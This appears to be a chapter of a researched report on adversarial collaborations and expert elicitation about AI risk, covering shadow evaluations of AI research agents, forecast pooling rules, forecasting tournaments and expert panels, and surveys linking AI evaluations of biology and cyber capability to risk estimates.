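This is good evidence that an agent can get through a bureaucratic process, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often it would succeed. The team says the test shows what is possible under favourable conditions. They warned Apple four weeks before publishing because spammers might do the same at scale. The invented phone number is also the kind of mistake behind the joint essay's doubt that AI would be reliable at everyday tasks.

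### Two unpublished papers

The second test, in the summer of 2026, was closer to the centre of the dispute. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced "shadow evaluations", in which researchers give an AI agent the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade what the agent writes. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

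That addresses problems with two common kinds of test. Automatically scored benchmarks leave out open-ended research. Sending AI-written papers to ordinary conference reviewers can test it, but reviewers' decisions are very inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The "Personas" paper is about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The "TabPFN" paper is about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model credits, extra money for computing and full access to the web. The team fixed a software fault, extended the deadline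 by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but gave no advice on the research.

| Score from the original authors | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments. They also reviewed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable, but the agents responded poorly when those ideas failed. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days writing a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work,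 an inference the reviewer called "a huge leap".

Both agents used less than half of their model credits. Their own AI reviewers never recommended accepting the papers and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

The team gave the TabPFN question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different program to check that the choice of model or software hadn't caused the mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same ones, but it used up all its credits in just over two days and found more realistic data.

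Two papers are a small sample. Before the test, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that an agent would produce a paper the original authors would at least weakly accept. Their median was 30%, and individual estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%. If the chance were 30% and the attempts were independent, both would fail 49% of the time (0.7²). Two rejections are about five times as likely if the true chance is 10% as if it is 60% (0.81 against 0.16), but they barely distinguish 10% from 30%. The logs provide considerably more evidence, because similar failures appeared in every run.

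The results are also becoming outdated, because both companies have since released better models. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for arguing that imminent, runaway self-improvement is unlikely, and that this could have affected the design and their reading of the logs. The reviewers were coauthors of the study. They knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. A member of the core team was also an author of the TabPFN paper. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, which paid for the 2023 project) and Schmidt Sciences funded the study, and OpenAI provided credits for testing its model. The team published the reviews and many of the logs, so outsiders can check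 some of its judgments.

### Is CRUX an adversarial collaboration?

CRUX meets only some of the conditions. Its participants disagree among themselves and recorded predictions before seeing any results. Some of the predictions were wrong. Nine of the eleven participants who answered a question about likely failures expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, which didn't happen.

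But the people who most clearly hold the opposing view had no part in the design, and there was no arbiter. A team with a known position chose the questions, ran the agents and analysed the logs. Survey respondents were asked how well the agents would do, but not what the result would imply about the automation of AI research. Eleven of the twelve also said beforehand that better software around the model would or might fix a failure, which gave them a reason to discount one.

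The team took no second survey, so the study can't show whether any of the twelve changed their minds. There is little sign that it changed either camp's views. The *AI 2027* authors changed their forecasts substantially, but they name METR's report as the biggest reason. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the rejected papers as support for what they already thought. A crux with a high value of discrimination, in the 2023 study's terms, should have narrowed the gap between the camps, but by November 2026 the gap was probably wider than when they wrote their essay together.

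The METR report and the shadow evaluations can both be right, because AI could make Anthropic's research much faster by doing the engineering while people choose the questions and decide when to abandon an idea. The camps disagree about how long people will be needed for those decisions. Kirgis and colleagues concede that AI might accelerate AI research without ever mastering the open-ended skills they tested. They also point out that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise bad papers, developers could use them to train better AI researchers. (Both papers the AI reviewers read were bad, so nobody knows if they would have recognised a good one.) The same result could therefore be evidence of a lasting weakness or of one that training will soon remove.

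Shadow evaluations would suit a real adversarial collaboration because new unpublished papers keep appearing and researchers can repeat the test on each new model. Kirgis and colleagues have invited opponents to join follow-up studies. The two camps could choose the papers and reviewers together, then write down how an accepted paper would change their forecasts.

That last step matters because the next disagreement is already visible. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, the team writes that even if agents overcome these limitations, shortages of computing power, slow real-world experiments or bottlenecks nobody has noticed yet could hold back progress. They may be right, but unless they say in advance how much weight they would give an accepted paper, the argument could continue even if the *AI 2027* authors win the test.

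## Expert elicitation and forecast pooling, and their record on AI

Most of the joint projects on AI have ended with the two camps still giving different numbers. Expert elicitation uses those numbers as its input. An organiser usually lets the panellists read one another's reasons, then combines their final answers with a formula. The panellists don't have to persuade one another, and once a question resolves, anyone can check how good the forecast was. Analysts have used versions of the method on nuclear reactors, volcanoes and epidemics, where people often have to decide before better data are available.

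### Asking, scoring and weighting

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the best-known procedure, Delphi, in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts answer again. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity prevents a famous professor from swaying the others, but experts may still move towards the middle of the group's answers because it feels safe.

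The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) allows more argument. Each expert researches the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess. The facilitator shows the group all the numbers without names, and the experts discuss why they differ. Sometimes they find they had read the question differently. They don't have to reach a consensus. Each expert then privately estimates again, and the facilitator averages the second set of answers.

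To reward honest answers, the organiser needs a proper scoring rule, under which people expect their best score when they report what they believe. The usual example is the Brier score. If p is the forecast, and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the penalty is (p − x)². Suppose a forecaster privately believes 10%. Reporting 10% gives an expected penalty of

0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.09

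Reporting 0% or 20% raises it to 0.10, so there is nothing to gain by shading the number in either direction.

Some experts also deserve more weight than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, sets the weights with seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, about one of 20 true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and 50th, nine between the 50th and 95th, and one above the 95th.

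Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss those proportions by at least as much by chance. An expert with counts of 1, 8, 10 and 1 scores about 0.97, while an overconfident expert with counts of 6, 5, 4 and 5 scores about 0.00001. Cooke multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off.

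### Pooling 20% and 0.12%

Combining the answers sounds like a formality, but on AI risk the formula can matter more than anything the panel discussed. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the two groups finished with medians of 20% and 0.12%. The simple average of those is 10.1%. Another common rule, the geometric mean of odds, first converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 0.25 and 0.0012. Then

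√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173

and converting 0.0173 back into a probability gives 1.7%. The simple average is about six times as high, although the two opinions are the same.

The make-up of the panel matters too. The table assumes that every concerned member says 20% and every sceptic says 0.12%.

| Panel | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concerned, three sceptical | 5.1% | 0.45% | 0.12% |
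| Equal numbers | 10.1% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| Three concerned, one sceptical | 15.0% | 6.2% | 20% |

How best to combine forecasts depends on why people disagree. The simple average makes sense if one camp is right and nobody can tell which, because an even chance of a 20% risk or a 0.12% risk amounts to a risk of about 10%. The geometric mean makes more sense if everyone is estimating the same thing with some error, because people tend to misjudge small probabilities by a factor rather than by a fixed number of percentage points.

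The geometric mean also responds more consistently to new evidence. If both camps see evidence that doubles their odds, the odds of the geometric pool double too. The simple average rises from 10.1% to 16.8%, but doubling its odds would give 18.3%.

But the geometric mean is very sensitive to forecasts near zero. The lowest forecast in the 2023 study was 0.0001%. Replacing 0.12% with that figure leaves the simple average at about 10% but cuts the geometric pool from 1.7% to 0.05%. A single forecast of zero would make the geometric pool zero.

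So the simple average would favour concerned people and the geometric mean would favour sceptics. The camps would have to choose a rule before they saw the forecasts. If they couldn't agree on one, publishing the two groups' forecasts separately would be more honest than pooling them.

### Questions nobody can check in time

Forecasts can be scored only once the outcome is known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Tournaments also can't reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction.

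Ezra Karger and others proposed reciprocal scoring to get around this problem. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into groups that can't communicate with each other, and scores each person on how well they predict another group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to try to get the right answer, they can best predict its median by doing the same.

The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for predicting opinion. A forecaster who has noticed something everybody else missed will score best by repeating their mistake. The incentive also depends on whose median the organiser uses. If the organiser scores a concerned expert against a panel of sceptics, the expert will score best by reporting the sceptics' low number, whatever the expert privately thinks.

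### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament combined many of these ideas. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other causes. The tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments before giving their final forecasts.

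At the end of a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), describes large disagreements and minimal convergence. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) adds that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments.

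(With these medians the pooling rule matters less, because they are closer together. The simple average is 1.7% and the geometric mean of odds 1.1%.)

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students.

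| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters expected too much from clean energy, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

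Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual forecasters, however, failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That may have been enough to beat the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. This is good evidence for pooling, but it reflects less well on the individual forecasters. The algorithms did have an advantage, because many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly.

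The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust. It sorted participants by short-run accuracy and compared their views on risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the less accurate ones.

That result leaves open whether forecasting skill helps with long-range questions, because participants' accuracy differed little between groups, 38 questions are a noisy test of one person's skill, and nobody yet knows which long-range forecasts are right. The mix of questions also matters. On the four AI questions, experts assigned about two and a half times as much probability to what happened as superforecasters did, and AI experts were also more worried about extinction. A concerned reader could argue that only the AI questions should count, though a sceptic could answer that four related questions about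 test performance are weak evidence about extinction.

Cooke's method wouldn't avoid this argument, because the organiser would have to choose the seed questions. Using all 38 would probably give superforecasters and experts similar weights, while using only the four about AI would give the experts more weight and raise the pooled estimate of extinction risk.

### A monthly panel

The institute has asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for forecasts about AI roughly every month since June 2025. In the first three surveys, 339 experts answered at least once: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Arvind Narayanan, who sees AI as a normal technology, co-wrote the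 paper. His involvement should make it harder for sceptics to dismiss the panel as the concerned camp's project.

LEAP's experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy and good explanations. The panel itself often resolves questions that only judgment can settle. In December 2030, for instance, the institute will ask the panellists whether AI progress was "slow", "moderate" or "rapid". Forecasters today have to predict the panel's answer, so LEAP has some of the same problems as reciprocal scoring.

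People who accepted the invitation differed somewhat from those who declined. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% of respondents worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results did not change meaningfully.

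They also measured how much of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement. On many questions, panellists give a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile, from which Murphy and colleagues estimate each person's whole range of expectations. The variance of all these ranges put together is then

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's means

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each expert's own variance is 100, and the variance of their means is also 100, so half of the total variance comes from individual uncertainty and half from disagreement. In the real panel, 49% came from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. Getting everyone to agree on a central forecast would therefore remove only about half of the variance.

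The panel's disagreement doesn't follow professional lines. Forecasting Research Institute researchers made 408 comparisons between the four kinds of expert and found a statistically significant difference in only 7.8% of them, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists on this panel weren't notably more sceptical than industry staff. Superforecasters were indistinguishable from experts on 69% of forecasts.

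In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked the first survey's question about how important AI will be by 2040. On the question's scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster forecast rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's forecasts hardly changed.

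The superforecasters changed their minds about twice as much as the experts, and on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. The median superforecaster expected an AI model to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

The same survey asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. By November the *AI 2027* forecasters thought something close to this could well happen before 2028. This is one of the more useful disagreements in the field because a few years of data should show which forecast was badly wrong.

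### A forecast about famous mathematics problems

One of the panel's forecasts has already had a hard test. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven "Millennium Prize" problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts' forecasts, made that August and September, of whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another.

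| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Top tenth of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% | at least 44.5% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% | at least 65.4% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% | at least 95% |

Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Experts with high forecasts often mentioned AI's gold medals at the mathematical olympiad and a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems. Experts with low forecasts argued that olympiad problems take an afternoon and need only known techniques, while a Millennium problem might require new concepts. Many of them doubted that current kinds of AI system could do this.

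Less than a year after the survey closed, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A group of independent mathematicians checked it with several proof-checking programs and confirmed the next day that every step was valid (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

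Other forecasters had done no better than the panel. On the forecasting site Metaculus in late 2025, the median date for anyone to solve the next Millennium problem was September 2031, and for the Riemann hypothesis it was December 2059, though only 61 people had answered the first question and 21 the second. OpenAI had set its model to work on all six open problems, but even its own researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any", as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

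If an event happens, a 10% forecast gets a Brier score penalty of 0.81, while a 50% forecast gets 0.25. One surprise isn't enough to show that 10% was unreasonable, since events with a 10% chance should happen a tenth of the time. The forecasters' explanations look worse than the number itself. People who said 10% because they were unsure have less to revise than people who said it because they thought language models were incapable of such work.

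Officially, though, the question is still open and may resolve as "no" at the end of 2027. A "yes" requires a credible report from the Clay institute that somebody has found a solution. A majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and probably could not have been made without it. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and OpenAI has said it won't claim one.

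Originality may not be simple to judge for Navier–Stokes. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using AI tools from both companies. OpenAI says its researchers and agents didn't see this work before its release. But the two mathematicians had used OpenAI's tools, and the company concedes that its models may have benefited from anonymised records of those sessions.

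Some experts gave low forecasts for 2027 because they expected the Clay institute to be slow. They may be right, but so may people who thought AI couldn't do the mathematics, and the scores wouldn't distinguish between them. The question has a validity problem, like a bad benchmark, because people wanted to know about AI but the answer depends partly on the institute's caution. The delay explains much less of the 2030 forecast, which was still only 20%.

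### Whether everybody made the same mistake

The institute said at the panel's launch that it would score the forecasts as questions resolved. Todd (2026), one of the panellists, seems to have published the most detailed scoring so far, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, so isn't a neutral judge, but the post also grades Todd's own forecasts. Todd calls one of them, a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, "woefully off".

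The table below combines some of Todd's comparisons with one from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. FrontierMath is a set of problems that can take a mathematician hours or days to solve, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 75% (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
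| Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks, because 33% meant solving five problems out of 15, and earlier models had solved three between them, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. The FrontierMath result is much harder to discount, because AI passed the median forecast for 2030 four years early.

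These misses are all in the same direction, but they aren't independent. FrontierMath, the olympiad and the Millennium problems all depend on how good AI is at mathematics, so a forecaster who misjudged that would have missed all three. Counting them as three separate failures would exaggerate how bad the forecasters were.

Forecasters have also overestimated AI. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the best score was 72% when they made their forecasts for 2025. Many expected it to end the year near 90%, but it reached about 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Todd notes that most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

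That helps to explain why the record hasn't settled the argument. People who expected capabilities to grow quickly were right about mathematics, and people who expected society to change slowly were right about the economy.

The *AI 2027* scenario erred in the opposite direction from the panel, because measured progress was slower than it predicted. The size of the gap depends on how the predictions are pooled. Lifland and Kokotajlo originally estimated progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and taking the median gives 84%. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion.

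So nearly everyone on the panel made the error, but not everyone in the debate did. The simple average, the median and the geometric mean of odds all fall between the lowest and highest forecasts, so these pooling methods, like bridging ranking, leave a shared error in place. Adding the *AI 2027* team's forecasts to the panel's would probably have improved on the panel's results, though perhaps not on the *AI 2027* team's own.

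Some forecasters try to improve a pooled forecast by "extremising" it, or pushing it away from 50%. They reason that each panellist has only part of the evidence, so the group as a whole should be more confident than its average member. One method is to raise the odds to a power such as 1.5. That would have moved the Millennium forecast from 10% to about 3.6%, even further from what happened.

### Forecasts from AI systems

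The panel also underestimated how soon AI programs would become skilled forecasters themselves. Early in 2026, panellists predicted when AI would beat a baseline set by superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2033. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by July the institute had announced that AI had probably reached parity, meaning that its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of skilled humans. Parity is easier to reach than a win, but it came much sooner than most panellists' dates suggested.

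Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had already questioned what an AI victory would mean. The human baseline dates from 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, with a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps more than judgment does. So many AI systems take the test that one might pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to look for flaws, but its objections to the test's validity are fair.

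The forecaster de Neufville now thinks language models are close to competing with the best humans on social and political questions, partly because of AI's success with open mathematical problems. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that they couldn't compete. Public changes of mind like this are hard to find in the adversarial collaborations, though de Neufville also works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

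A panel of AI forecasters would be cheap to run, and an organiser could ask it the same question every week. But Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody knows how well their skill carries over to less ordinary questions, such as conditional ones, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. The cruxes in the 2023 study were all conditional questions. For now, an AI forecaster's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is open to the same doubt as a human's, because its record is on a different kind of question.

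### What a good record would prove

If there is no AI catastrophe by 2100, the sceptic who said 0.12% will have given that outcome a probability of 99.88%, and the concerned person who said 20% will have given it 80%. The ratio is only 1.25, so even reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the sceptic had the better forecast. A catastrophe would favour the concerned person's forecast by 167 to one, but it might leave nobody alive to score the forecasts.

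People learn even less from waiting a few years. If the concerned person thinks the risk is the same each year from 2023 to 2100, reaching 2030 safely favours the sceptic's view by a factor of about 1.02. Someone who expects most of the danger around the time superintelligence arrives would learn more from surviving that period, but the camps disagree about when that will be.

Most of the other forecasts that have resolved are about what AI can do. Sceptics can be badly wrong about these without giving up their main argument. The median sceptic in the 2023 study already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 suggests that this may come sooner than they thought, but it doesn't show that people will lose control of AI when that happens.

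Timing matters, though, because several sceptics gave low forecasts on the expectation that society would have a long time to adapt. Anyone who relied on that should probably be more worried after 2026. How much more depends on how they think an AI catastrophe would happen, and the panel's scores for mathematics and revenue don't test those views. Forecasts of narrower harms, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks, come closer to testing them.

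The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. It includes the number of major public health emergencies, the share of people in rich countries who work, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave the Bostrom question a 1% chance of resolving "yes", and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, provided that both camps accepted Bostrom's judgment.

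## From evaluation results to risk estimates: elicitation, panels and outside review

Biological weapons are one of the few AI dangers for which experts have written down in advance what a particular test result would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

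Everyone estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates under 13 assumptions about what language models could do. One assumption was that AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
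|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into giving help it should refuse) and a law requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. In the median forecast, they would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. An AI company can't achieve this alone, because other firms do the screening.

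The second and third rows look inconsistent. An AI that lets half of non-experts make live influenza seems much closer to a disaster than one that does well on a test, yet the median expert found the test result slightly more worrying. Perhaps experts took the test result as a sign that the AI could help with many viruses, not only influenza. More likely, the medians are too rough for such a small difference to be meaningful.

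### Turning a dispute about danger into a question about a test

Suppose two people would both put the risk at 1.5% if a model passed the virology test and at 0.2% if it didn't. One thinks a pass is 60% likely and the other 10%, so their current forecasts are 0.98% and 0.33%. Their forecasts differ only because they disagree about how good the models are at virology. Running the test would give them the same forecast.

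This works only if they agree on the conditional forecasts. If one of them would stay at 0.3% after a pass, a pass would widen their disagreement, as a "yes" would have done for Blake and Yael in the 2023 study. Even then, they would know what to argue about next.

The median expert's low baseline also depended on models being unlikely to pass soon. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if a model passes can give a pass at most a one-in-five chance. Most experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

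In April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists in tests by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The institute thinks models had probably also reached a second of the 13 capabilities, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats. If the experts stood by their survey answers, their median forecast should have risen to about 1.5%.

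### A trial with real beginners

Another survey, begun after that result, suggests that forecasts did not rise that far. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, although the survey used a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage.

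These were different people from the first panel. Some may not have heard about o3, and others may have trusted the safeguards. Still, people seem to react less to an actual test result than they expect to. The 2023 study had the same weakness.

The second survey was mainly meant to predict the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 beginners eight weeks, laboratory materials and very little instruction. They had to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

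| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of the whole sample | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to five successes among 76 people without language models and four among 77 people with them. A trial with so few successes could easily miss a modest benefit. But it is strong evidence against the median forecast of 27%, which would have meant about 21 successes in the group with language models.

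Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They changed this forecast less than their forecasts of what beginners could do, which is reasonable because laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs.

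The range of forecasts also narrowed. The middle half had initially run from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Parry and colleagues take the narrowing as a sign of greater consensus, but the forecasters had seen each other's numbers as well as the trial, so some may have moved towards the group. The narrowing is still an improvement on 2023, when two months of argument without new data hardly changed anything.

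The forecasters also said in advance how they would revise their estimates if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. If 25% of beginners succeeded with language models and 5% without, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half succeeded with language models, it would rise to 1.3%. Either result would surprise most of them, because their median forecast for the success rate with language models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

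Repeating the trial would probably teach them more than another written test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the virology test for a newer model, presents it as a measure of knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". On a similar test about human pathogens, every model in that report scored between 48.3% and 61%. SecureBio says that 31% is already better than the median expert biologist answering questions in their own field. Models had matched experts on paper before the Active Site trial as well, and the beginners who used them did no better. (The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so its result may not hold for current ones.)

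### From hacking problems to cyber losses

The biology survey asked for one number covering everything between a test score and an epidemic. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a study by the French nonprofit SaferAI, tried breaking the path into steps instead, with Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions. The participants included researchers from Cisco and Inria, a French computer science institute.

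*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a fuller version of the method:

1. The modellers describe a way in which someone could cause harm and divide it into parameters, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success at each stage.
2. They choose a benchmark for each parameter. Five of its tasks, from easy to hard, stand for five levels of AI capability.
3. Using the IDEA protocol, experts estimate the parameter at every level, assuming attackers have a model that can do that task.
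4. The modellers combine the second round of estimates.

An invented example shows how the result changes with capability. Ten criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year. They break in 5% of the time, 40% of the break-ins lead to a ransom, and the average ransom costs the victim $2 million. The expected loss is

10 × 20 × 0.05 × 0.4 × $2 million = $8 million

If a more capable model raised the number of groups to 15 and the chance of breaking in to 10%, the loss would be $24 million. A sceptic who thinks that figure is too high has to say which of the five numbers is wrong, and there may be data on some of them.

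Splitting up the estimate doesn't remove disagreement, however. If one expert's answer is 1.5 times as high as another's on each of the five parameters, their final estimates differ by a factor of 7.6. If each answer is instead equally likely to be too high or too low by that factor, and the errors are independent, the final estimate is typically off by a factor of only about 2.5. Opposing camps are likely to lean consistently in their own directions, so small differences on each parameter could compound into a large one even if every answer is reasonable. Publishing only the average would then hide the disagreement between the camps.

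The work is also slow. For a model with 20 parameters, each expert must give 100 best guesses per round, plus the ranges, so the rounds are spread over a longer period and experts answer in their own time.

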